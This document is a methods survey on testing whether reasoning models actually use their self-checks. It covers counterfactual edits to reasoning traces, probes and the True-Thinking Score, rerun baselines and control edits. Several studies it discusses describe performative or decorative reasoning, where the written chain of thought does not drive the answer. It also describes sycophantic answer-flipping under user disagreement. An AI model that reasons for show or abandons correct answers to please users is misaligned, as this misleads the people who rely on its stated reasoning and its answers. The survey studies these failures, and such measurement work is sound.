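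So repairs have to be counted as a share of the first answers that were wrong. Kang and colleagues don't report this share, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. The table gives one for Qwen3-8B, calculated by dividing the rise in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. The rise is net of any right answers that reflection made wrong, so the true share repaired should be at least this large.

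| Benchmark | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Wrong first answers repaired (net) | Accuracy lost by stopping at the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 4.2 points |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 5.8 points |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 3.0 points |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 3.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 3.0 points |

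The 67% is probably too high. Human annotators rejected about 6% of the candidate answers the language model extracted, and only 7.8% of first answers on MATH-500 counted as wrong, so some of the apparent repairs may be extraction errors. The same could be true of Olympiad Bench.

The last column comes from an actual intervention, in which Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and ended Qwen3-8B's thinking at the first one. This reduced token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 3.8 points on average, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had appeared to add. The two measures differ on individual benchmarks. On AIME 2024, reflection seemed to add only 0.4 points, but stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had reached an answer, which would inflate the loss.

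Pooling all reflections also gives extra weight to problems with little to correct. Qwen3-8B produced 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 but only 3.7 on the much harder AIME 2025. If a model corrects an answer once and then confirms the new one five times, five of its six reflections count as confirmatory.

Reflections may be useful in training even when they correct nothing. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on sets of traces cut at the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer. Each set had the same total number of tokens. Going from one candidate to six raised the accuracy of the models' first answers by 3.75 points, but the gain from correcting those answers grew by only 0.3 points.

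### Checks before the first answer, and checks by agents

A count that starts at the first complete answer leaves out every check the model made before it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds 19.1 of these local checks per trace, about three times the 6.1 checks of a finished answer. When the model corrected an earlier step, the correction was more likely to be right than the original, and the model was more likely to use it in deriving a correct final answer. This evidence is observational too, but it suggests that answer-change counts miss the checks most likely to matter.

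*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studies ten agents that work through a computer's command line, and reports figures that take the available errors into account. The agents tried to verify 99.5% of their completed attempts. When a check signalled an error, it was right 92.7% of the time on average, but many errors went undetected, and the agents repaired only about half of those they found. These agents seem to check in earnest but often badly, which is a different fault from checking for show, though removing the check could have little effect in either case.

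### Steps selected because nothing moved

Li and colleagues measured activity inside the model rather than changes in its answer. They studied nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each step of a trace, they applied the model's output layer to its internal activations, a technique called the *logit lens*, to get the probability of the correct answer. They compared this probability with whether the text had stated that answer yet. They labelled a step "confabulated" if the two disagreed and the probability moved by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. Such steps made up 58.0% of the mismatches they detected.

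Li and colleagues recognised that some of these steps might be real checks that happened to confirm the answer. To test this, they examined 314 instances containing 1,704 confabulated steps. The model's committed answer did not change during any of these steps, and 90.1% of them moved that answer's probability by less than 0.001. They argue that real verification would have revised the answer at least occasionally.

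The sample included only steps at which the probability hardly moved. A check that found an error and corrected the answer would have produced a large jump, which would have excluded it. The perfect stability across 314 instances is therefore largely a result of this selection. The 90.1% figure does mean that most of the selected steps moved the probability far less than the threshold allowed, but it can't be used to estimate how often checks in general lead to revisions.

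Their replacement experiment is better evidence, because it has a matched control. In 1,733 traces, they replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from a confabulated step in another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they made the same replacement at a nearby or randomly chosen step. But the rest of the trace stayed in place, including any later statement of the answer, so the model may have copied the answer from there, as in Garcia's experiments. That would explain why even a random replacement lowered accuracy so little. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the text at those steps isn't always dispensable.

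Li and colleagues also cut traces at a confabulated step and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than with a cut at a random step and 2.8 points higher than at a nearby step. This comparison favours their conclusion because they cut each trace at the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable. The advantage over a nearby cut disappeared on MATH-500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA.

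Another experiment added a check instead of removing one. It appended "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished traces on 40 questions per benchmark and let the model continue. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 10% to 62.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on PrOntoQA fell from 87.5% to 65%. The rise on GPQA-Diamond may have come from giving the model another chance to state an answer rather than from checking. The benchmark has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a starting score of 10% suggests that many of the first responses contained no readable answer.

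### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues edit each step directly and measure how far the answer's probability moves. They treat each sentence as a step, and they calculate its True-Thinking Score, or TTS, as follows:

1. Cut the trace after the step, append "The final result is", and record the probability of y\*, the answer the model gives when forced to answer after its full trace.
2. Add a random offset between −3 and 3, but never zero, to the numbers in the step, and record the probability of y\* again. If the step contains no numbers, delete it.
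3. Repeat both measurements after adding offsets to the numbers in all the earlier steps.

The earlier steps are the *context*, which is intact in the first two measurements and perturbed in the others. This gives two differences:

necessity = Pr(y\* | context intact, step intact) − Pr(y\* | context intact, step perturbed)

sufficiency = Pr(y\* | context perturbed, step intact) − Pr(y\* | context perturbed, step perturbed)

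TTS = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Because of the absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from y\* also counts as used. The sufficiency term is meant to account for redundant steps, which may matter only when the earlier working is wrong.

Here is the calculation for the check in 48 + 76 + 39, treated as a single step. All the probabilities are made up.

| | Context intact, check intact | Context intact, check perturbed | Context perturbed, check intact | Context perturbed, check perturbed | TTS |
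|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.265 |
| Model B | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.004 |

For model A, the necessity term is 0.03 and the sufficiency term is 0.50, so the score is their average, 0.265. Nearly all of it comes from the sufficiency term, which is measured with the first calculation wrong. When the first calculation is wrong, model B gives some other answer whatever the check contains, and its score is 0.004.

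Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, so model B's check would qualify. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored this low, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These percentages cover all types of step, and most of the low-scoring steps are calculations. High scores are rare, at least in the smaller models. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's traces on AIME problems, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

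### How a useful check can get a low score

The sufficiency term partly addresses the objection that the model had no error to catch, because it puts errors into the earlier steps. But these errors are strange. Random offsets might turn "48 + 76 is 124" into "50 + 75 is 127", which is arithmetically wrong and inconsistent with the unchanged numbers in the question. The model may detect the contradiction and add up the original numbers. It would then answer 163 with or without an intact check, and the sufficiency term would be close to zero.

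Contradictions can also raise the score. If the check is intact and everything before it is wrong, the last number the model reads is 163. A model that copies the last number will answer 163, so the check will get a high score even though the model verified nothing.

Offsetting numbers is a poor way to perturb reasoning when the answer isn't a number. In one of the paper's examples of a decorative check, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then repeats the simplification. Perturbing this check shifted the model's confidence by less than a trillionth in the perturbed context and by only a few trillionths in the intact one. But the earlier working ends with "= cot x", which has no number to offset, so the perturbed context presumably still contained the answer. The sufficiency term would then be near zero even if the model would have used the check when the earlier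 steps lacked the answer.

The score also depends on forcing an answer after every sentence, so it has the same bias towards late steps as other forced-answer measures. "Let me check" contains no number, so the researchers would delete it, and deleting it is unlikely to affect an answer the model has to give immediately. "39 + 76 is 115" helps only if the model can add the remaining 48 without writing out the sum. The sentence that ends in 163 gets most of the credit. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average, which fits this explanation, though later steps may also matter more.

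In another of their examples, a check runs over several sentences. A model finds that the side of an octagon is about 4.14 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute" and works out the square root of 2 to more decimal places. It gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of the check scored below 0.005. The model may well have ignored the check, but a sentence that only gives the square root of 2 could hardly correct a wrong answer without the subtraction that follows. Perturbing the whole check at once would better test whether the model uses it.

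Redundancy causes a further problem when a trace contains two checks. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with no check and 97% of the time with one check or two. Deleting either check alone from a finished trace has no effect on accuracy, but deleting both lowers it by 7 points, so testing each deletion separately would make both checks look useless. The True-Thinking Score partly avoids this problem. When researchers score the first check, the model has to answer before it reads the second, so the second can't make the first look unnecessary. When they score the second check, the sufficiency term perturbs the first along with the rest of the context.

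### Pruning and steering

To support the score, Zhao and colleagues removed many steps at once and gave the shortened trace back to the model. On MATH, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they removed up to half of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy. This partly answers the redundancy objection. If the low-scoring steps had seemed unnecessary only because they could substitute for one another, removing them together should have lowered accuracy more.

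However, the model in this test reads a finished trace, so it may just be copying the result from a high-scoring sentence. The test doesn't show whether the model needed the removed steps when it first wrote the trace.

A training experiment comes closer to answering that. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. On new MATH problems, its accuracy stayed at 88% and its average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the token counts show a reduction of one third. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and traces were a fifth shorter. So the model could learn to do without much of what it used to write. But it already solved most of these problems, so the averages could hide some loss of error correction on the few where a check mattered.

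They also tested whether they could make a model use a step it had been ignoring. They averaged the model's internal activations over steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average over steps that scored zero. They then *steered* the model by adding this difference to its activations at a step. In one test, a model had answered correctly despite a perturbed step. Steering it at that step made the answer wrong in 55% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AMC problems, compared with 4% for a random vector of the same size. For the Llama-based model, the figure was only 17.6%. Each result comes from the most effective layer of the network, so the effect looks larger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

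The reverse test, in which Zhao and colleagues tried to make models disregard a perturbed step that had misled them, is less convincing. On AIME problems, the intervention restored a small Nemotron model's correct answer in 91.2% of cases, but a random vector did so in 76.5%.

The steering test on verification bears most directly on whether models ignore their checks. The researchers took cases in which the earlier steps were wrong, the check was right, every sentence of the check scored below 0.005, and the model still gave a wrong answer. Steering the model at the check recovered the right answer in at most about 51% of these cases. The objection that a passed check changes nothing doesn't apply here, because there was an error to catch and the trace contained the correction. Models do sometimes disregard a correct check, but the 51% isn't an estimate of how often they do so, because the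 researchers selected cases where this had happened.

Other researchers insert errors into the reasoning and measure how often a model recovers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to rewrite traces into partial solutions containing mistakes, which the tested models then had to continue. A model explicitly trained to self-verify recovered significantly more often than the base model or a model trained only to generate solutions. A count of confirmed answers could easily miss this difference, because it would appear only where there was a mistake to correct.

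### Reading the answer from inside the model

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether large reasoning models reach their answer before they write it. For DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the model's final answer from its internal activations partway through a trace. They also made the models answer at the same points, and used another language model as a monitor to judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

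The results depended heavily on the questions. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the MMLU knowledge test, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the gaps differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227.

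One DeepSeek-R1 trace is given as an example of performative reasoning. The question asks what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

Boppana and colleagues also looked for backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations, which overlap with what others call self-verification. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained 0.020 such events per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. They conclude that the events reflect real uncertainty, and they write in their abstract that the events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading.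 The rates support a weaker claim, because the most confident traces still had these events at nearly half the rate of the rest.

The timing results were also mixed. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as in windows without a shift. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. Changing the window or the threshold for a large shift changed the pattern considerably.

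This is evidence that models don't write checks entirely out of habit, but it is little help in judging whether a particular check had any influence. The confident traces are those where the probe's reading never moved much, so they can't include a check that overturned the model's answer and shifted the reading too.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, question what such probes detect. Just before a model names a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe may detect this information even if the model has not decided on anything. To distinguish this information from a decision, Han and colleagues trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would name and another to predict its final answer. They applied both probes to synthetic puzzles, at points where the model was about to name a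 wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one.

For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, not much better than the 18.6% expected by chance. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 86.7% for the first probe and 24.0% for the second.

However, the order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option letter. The probe beat a guess of the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and by 23.0 for the next letter. Its accuracy on the final answer was well above that baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, task, probe and positions all changed between the two experiments, and an attempt to vary the model and task separately failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.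 The reply therefore doesn't undermine the finding that models often have a readable answer early on MMLU. Han and colleagues dispute only that a readable answer shows the model has settled on a decision.

They also couldn't show that the probe's signal controls the answer. To test their steering method, they tried to push the model towards a different answer as it wrote its answer, but none of 400 answers changed. They draw no causal conclusion from this, since the method had failed this test. In a later exploratory experiment, they replaced the model's internal state just before it named a candidate with its state from before it named another candidate. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

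The distinction matters for verification because a check usually ends by restating the answer. In the running example, a probe applied just before the final 163 might read the number the model is about to write, and the steady reading could look like a decision that the check didn't affect. Even a probe that does read the final answer shows only which answer the model favours at that point, not what it would have answered if the check had come to 173.

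## Answers that change without an edit, or after a harmless one

Sampled continuations vary, so some of the answer flips in any editing experiment would have happened without the edit. The *rerun baseline* is how often two runs from the same unedited prefix end in different answers, and it is often higher than people expect.

### How often a rerun changes the answer

Suppose a model continues a prefix of the 48 + 76 + 39 trace and answers 163 in 80% of runs and 153 in the other 20%. Two independent runs agree if both give 163, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or if both give 153, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They disagree the remaining 32% of the time. In general, if the model gives answer a with probability p(a),

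rerun baseline = 1 − Σ p(a)²

An answer that looks fairly stable "flips" in about a third of reruns. An answer that the model gives 97% of the time still flips in 5.8% of them.

The 32% is an average over two cases. If the original run gave 163, a rerun differs from it 20% of the time, but if the original gave 153, a rerun differs 80% of the time. So if a study edits only traces ending in 163, 20% of the answers should flip by chance. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports a related pattern in real traces. When the researchers cut traces partway and regenerated the rest without an edit, the original answer came back more often if it had been correct, so correct and incorrect traces need separate baselines.

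### Why subtracting the baseline isn't enough

The obvious correction is to subtract the rerun baseline from the observed flip rate, but the result still isn't the effect of the edit. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one with probability p when the trace is unedited and q when it is edited. One run from each arm will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and the rerun baseline is 2p(1 − p). The difference between them is

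(p − q)(2p − 1)

The effect we want to measure is p − q, but subtraction gives (2p − 1)(p − q). The error is small when p is close to 1. At p = 0.8, subtraction removes 40% of the effect, and at p = 0.5 the result is zero regardless of how much the edit changed the answer.

The edited arm has its own rerun rate, which may be higher or lower. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, subtracts the average of the two arms' rerun rates instead. For exact answers, this leaves half the squared distance between the two answer distributions:

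½ Σ [p(a) − q(a)]²

With two possible answers, that equals (p − q)². The table applies both corrections to some made-up probabilities.

| Correct: unedited / edited | Flip rate between arms | Rerun rate: unedited / edited | Flip rate minus unedited rerun rate | Flip rate minus average rerun rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% / 91% | 11.5% | 5.8% / 16.4% | 5.6 points | 0.4 points | −6 points |
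| 80% / 65% | 41% | 32% / 45.5% | 9 points | 2.3 points | −15 points |
| 80% / 95% | 23% | 32% / 9.5% | −9 points | 2.3 points | +15 points |
| 50% / 90% | 50% | 50% / 18% | 0 points | 16 points | +40 points |

In the third row, the edit makes the model more accurate and more consistent, so answers flip less often between the arms than between unedited reruns. Someone who looked only at flips might conclude that the edit did nothing.

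Ning's measure is a sound way to detect a change, since it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It doesn't give the size of the change, particularly after averaging over questions. An average of 1 point could come from a 10-point effect on every question, or from a 100-point effect on one question in a hundred.

Ning studied a system that searches a collection of web pages before answering. The system was asked 400 questions twice with the original collection and twice with a larger one, with everything else kept fixed. Its answers differed in meaning 21.1% of the time between the two collections and 10.9% of the time when the collection stayed the same. For exact wording, the figures were 81.2% and 74.8%, so nearly all the changes in wording would have happened without enlarging the collection.

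On 40 of the 400 questions, the two answers within each state had the same meaning, but the answers differed between states. Asked about a fictional ship, for instance, the system twice answered *The Devastator* and then twice answered *The Executor*. Chance can produce this pattern even when nothing has changed. If the system gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the pattern will appear on 5% of questions. At the 10.9% rerun rate, and assuming two possible answers per question, chance would account for at most about 11 of the 40.

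### Comparing the answers directly

A simpler method is to run each arm many times and compare how often each answer appears. If the outcome is whether the model answers correctly, the difference between the two arms' accuracies is an estimate of p − q and needs no correction. The same is true for any answer chosen in advance, such as the one the model gives most often. Flip rates are also valid if each arm is compared with that fixed answer rather than with the other arm, because the rates are then 1 − p and 1 − q.

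Chance still makes the estimate uncertain. If 97 of 100 runs are correct with the check and 91 of 100 are correct without it, the 95% confidence interval for the six-point difference runs from about −0.5 to 12.5 points. These 200 runs on one question are therefore not quite enough to rule out a difference of zero.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Bogdan and colleagues used to score sentences, has a different problem. It can't be negative, so chance differences between the arms always push it up. When two distributions are close, the divergence between the observed shares p̂ and q̂ is approximately

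½ Σ [p̂(a) − q̂(a)]² / p(a)

If the edit has no effect, both arms sample from the same distribution p. With n runs in one arm and m in the other, the expected squared difference for answer a is p(a)[1 − p(a)](1/n + 1/m). Dividing by p(a) and adding up over k possible answers leaves Σ[1 − p(a)] = k − 1, so

expected divergence with no effect ≈ (k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

For two answers and 100 runs per arm, this is 0.01. For ten answers it is 0.09, more than twice the true divergence of 0.041 between the 91% and 97% distributions above. The formula assumes that every answer appears several times in each arm. If an answer appears in the edited runs but never in the unedited ones, the estimate is infinite unless the researcher adds a small count to every answer.

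The bias also depends on how many runs remain after filtering. If only 10 of 100 resampled runs count towards a sentence's counterfactual importance, the expected score is 0.055 when there are two possible answers and the sentence has no effect. If the model nearly always writes a check again when it is resampled, few runs are usable, so noise alone would give that check a higher score than other sentences.

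Shuffling the runs corrects the score for noise. The researcher pools the runs from both arms, splits them randomly into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the divergence. The average over a thousand shuffles estimates the divergence expected from noise alone, and the share of shuffles with a divergence at least as high as the original gives a p-value.

Another way to reduce noise is to predict which answer the edit should produce. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions with a known target answer and counts only flips to that target. If a researcher edits the check to give 173, random variation will seldom produce exactly 173. But a model that copies the last number will often produce it too. The method also usually doesn't work for deletions, because most have no target answer.

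### Measured baselines

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays to measure whether models abandon an answer when a user disagrees. Each replay contained a question, the model's earlier answer, and a line such as "I don't think your answer is right". The control was the same conversation with that line deleted. They scored both versions against the same earlier answer, so the difference between the two flip rates is a valid estimate of the line's effect.

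The rate at which models changed their answers in controls varied widely, so a single baseline for all models would be badly wrong for some of them. In one task, a program updates two counters for dozens of rounds, and the model has to say whether the result is above a threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in up to 26% of controls, even though the user had not disagreed with it. Three other models changed theirs in 0.0% to 1.1% of controls at the greatest depths tested.

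Researchers also can't calculate the baseline from how much a model's answers vary when it starts from scratch. If those three models had generated new answers independently of their earlier ones, the two would have differed 27% to 41% of the time. The answers changed less often than that because the earlier answer was in the conversation. For the same reason, a prefix that ends just after "124 + 39 is 163" probably has a much lower baseline than one that ends before it, so the rerun has to start from the same point as the edited run.

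The number of runs per comparison also matters. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, examined whether reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changes a model's answer. They gave three closed models 535 MMLU questions with the options in four orders, and repeated the original order once.

| Model | Changed when asked again in the same order | Changed between the original and another order | Changed at least once across four orders |
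|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

In the last column, reordering looks about twice as disruptive as asking again, at least partly because that column covers four answers instead of two, which gives chance more opportunities to produce a difference. With an 80/20 split between two answers, two runs disagree 32% of the time, while four runs include at least one disagreement 59% of the time. When Ok and colleagues compared pairs of answers in both cases, only gpt-6-luna showed a clear effect of reordering, about 4 points.

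### Temperature zero

Reruns at temperature zero often differ, though many researchers assume they will be identical. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but computers round the numbers they add, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that a prompt can produce different tokens depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with others.

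This can happen even when the hardware does not behave randomly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the server may put the same request into a different batch each time. The order of the additions changes with the batch, and so do the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

These differences matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times, batched with different sets of other prompts. Larger batches produced more variation. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably. Mid-range probabilities change more because a small change in a token's score changes its probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

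Near ties are uncommon, but a long reasoning trace has many positions where one could occur. If rounding changed the chosen token at one position in 10,000, a trace of 5,000 tokens would have a 39% chance of changing at least once. Many of the changed traces would still reach the same answer.

The server may also process the edited and unedited arms differently. Servers often store their calculations for a prefix and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that this reuse changes the arithmetic even when the server handles one request at a time. The server may already have stored its calculations for an unedited prefix, but it has to process an edited one afresh from the edit onwards. Researchers should turn this reuse off in both arms or make sure it happens equally in both.

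Software that fixes the order of the additions can make reruns identical, which reduces the rerun baseline to zero. But if the model is close to a tie, removing a comma could still change its output as easily as removing a check. A researcher who saw no flips in reruns and a flip after the edit would wrongly attribute the flip to the content of the check.

### Harmless edits as a baseline

The natural control is therefore an edit that shouldn't change the answer. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested whether irrelevant details affect models' decisions about loans, hiring and other matters. It included 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, such as "significant" for "substantial". At a temperature of 0.1 or below, about 5% of the decisions changed.

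They then used 5% as the baseline for all 11 models, which seems too crude. GLM-5 changed only 1.1% of its decisions when they swapped names, credentials or phrasing in the main experiment, so its rate for harmless edits is probably well below 5%. With a 5% baseline, a real effect of 3% in that model would be mistaken for noise.

Harmless edits can be a much stricter test than reruns. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses both to test changes to medical prompts, such as rewriting them in an uncertain or colourful tone. Fourteen effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of them could not be distinguished from the effect of a harmless paraphrase. The changed tone did affect the answers in those 12 cases, and a larger sample might have separated its effect from that of a paraphrase.

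A harmless edit to a verification step might turn "39 + 76 is 115" into "76 + 39 is 115". If this edit changes the answer as often as replacing 115 with 125 does, the experiment hasn't shown that the model uses the result of the check.

### Random edits of the same size

Researchers can also make the same kind of edit to content chosen at random. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this in *ICE* for explanations that pick out the words that supposedly determined a model's output. They kept the explanation's top 20% of words, removed or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They then repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The *win rate* is how often the explanation's words preserved more of the prediction than a random set did.

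For example, the model rates the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". When everything else is deleted, the score is 0.72 and the explanation beats 92% of the random sets. When words from other reviews replace the rest, the score is 0.61 and the explanation beats 68% of them.

The type of edit often made a large difference. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate for Llama 3.2's attention-based explanations was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the rate was instead higher with replacement, at 91.8% compared with 71.3% for deletion. In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching the type of edit moved the result across the 55% threshold the researchers used for positive evidence.

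In 18 of 56 deletion tests, the explanation beat random words less than half the time. In half of those 18 tests, its win rate was within five points of 50%, so some of these explanations may be no worse than random. Others were clearly bad. One method repeatedly selected the word "a" and ignored the adjectives.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared raw scores for reasoning steps with win rates against random steps, in 120 combinations of model, task and measure. The two verdicts differed in 53 combinations, and in 49 of those the raw score was positive but the comparison with random steps was not. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama-70B had a raw score of 0.95, which suggests that the chosen steps mattered a great deal, but a win rate of only 0.19. The researchers conclude that removing almost any text damaged the output.

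Another explanation is that most of the steps were needed. In a calculation where every line depends on the one before, removing any line may ruin the answer, so removing a particular line will do no more damage than removing a random one. Ties make this worse, because the word-level test counts a tie as a loss. If the step-level test does the same and every deletion changes the answer, every step gets a win rate of zero. Comparing a step with random steps shows whether it matters more than they do, but a harmless edit to the step itself is a better test of whether it matters at all.

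### Twenty control edits per question

*When Names Change Verdicts* also describes a test that gives each case its own controls. For each swap, such as one name for another, the researchers make 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. Each edit scores 1 if it changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't, and the real swap wins if its score exceeds the average of its 20 controls. A win rate above 55% is supposed to confirm that the swap has an effect beyond random disturbance.

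The idea is good, but the 55% threshold doesn't work. A case can only count as a win if the swap changed the decision, so the win rate can't be higher than the flip rate. The highest flip rate for any subject area was 22.6%, for credentials in finance, so no swap could reach a 55% win rate within a subject area, even if the control edits never changed a decision. The paper gives no win rates, so its conclusions rest on the comparison with 5%.

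The same data would support a better test. If the real swap were no different from the controls, it would be no more likely to change the decision than any other of the 21 edits to that case. To test this, the researcher picks one of the 21 at random in each case, counts how many of the chosen edits changed the decision, and repeats this many times. If the real swaps changed more decisions than nearly all of these random selections, they probably had an effect of their own. The size of that effect is the flip rate for the real swaps minus the average flip rate for the controls.

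### Filler that changes how the model reasons

Both kinds of control assume that the control text is fairly neutral, but even irrelevant text can change how a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) compares how models reason about the same problems alone and with unrelated material, such as a long passage of Shakespeare. The unrelated material shortened reasoning traces by up to 74%. In Qwen3-32B, long irrelevant text shortened the part before the first candidate answer by 12.4% and the part after it, where the model would check its answer, by 36.1%.

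The traces had also changed, so the model might have checked less because of what it had already written. To separate this effect from that of the irrelevant text in the prompt, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt.

| Irrelevant tokens in the prompt | Reasoning ended | Contained "wait" | Contained "but" |
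|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| 128 | 26% | 10% | 38% |
| 16,000 | 46% | 5% | 20% |

The trace up to the cut was the same in every row, so the added text made the model stop sooner and question itself less. Adding 128 tokens had only a small effect, so this is probably less of a concern for edits that replace a sentence or two. But tool results can run to thousands of tokens, and replacing one with filler of the same length could suppress the model's later checks.

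Filler in the prompt can also account for much of an apparent effect. *The Quine Test* (2026) measures how closely a model's answers to a set of questions match its usual ones. The match was 0.979 when the researchers simply repeated the questions and 0.918 after the model had read a description of itself. Unrelated text of the same length, about ocean currents or everyday scenes, lowered it to 0.954 or 0.943, so between 40% and 60% of the drop would have occurred without the self-description.

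Similarly, Huang and Zhang found that giving models a written rationale for their earlier answer made some of them less likely to abandon it under pressure. Filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument had much of the same effect. For one model, a more neutral filler was 2.3 times as long as the rationale, so that comparison couldn't separate the effect of content from that of length.

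### What the control edit should match

A good control differs from the edit under test only in the content the researcher wants to study. The table shows what this requires when a researcher replaces the check in the 48 + 76 + 39 trace with an unrelated fact.

| Property | Problem if it differs | A suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer irrelevant text can shorten later reasoning | Removes and adds about as many tokens |
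| Position | Models recover more easily from some positions than others | Falls between the first calculation and the final answer |
| Type of edit | Deletion and replacement can give opposite results | Also replaces text instead of deleting it |
| Fluency | Odd text can make the next predictions less certain | Has similar excess surprise |
| Mention of the answer | The model may copy a stated answer | Also removes one statement of 163 |

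A single control rarely meets all these conditions. Near the end of a trace, most passages that state the answer are checks or conclusions, so there may be nothing suitable to replace. Two imperfect controls with different weaknesses are then better, such as a reworded check and an edit to a nearby passage that doesn't mention 163. For an agent, the researcher also needs to replay the run from the same step with nothing changed.

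Rewording can also disturb the model, as the paraphrases in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* did. Comparing the reworded control with the unedited arm shows how large this effect is.

Researchers should check the size of the edits a language model made, because it may not have followed instructions. *The Reliance Hypothesis* adds mistakes to traces in several languages. The typical edit was tiny, and 49% to 67% of edits changed a single item, but some rewrote or truncated the whole trace, mostly in Swahili and Bengali. These larger edits could make models look more dependent on their reasoning in those languages. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) raises the same concern about the tests of Lanham and colleagues, which compare tasks without establishing that the edits were equally strong.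 It proposes having a language model rate the strength of each edit, so that researchers can compare answer changes at the same strength.

### Analysing the runs

With three arms, the effect of the content is the accuracy after the control edit minus the accuracy after the edit under test. Researchers should calculate this difference for each question and then average the results. Questions vary greatly in difficulty, and comparing each question with itself keeps that variation from obscuring the effect.

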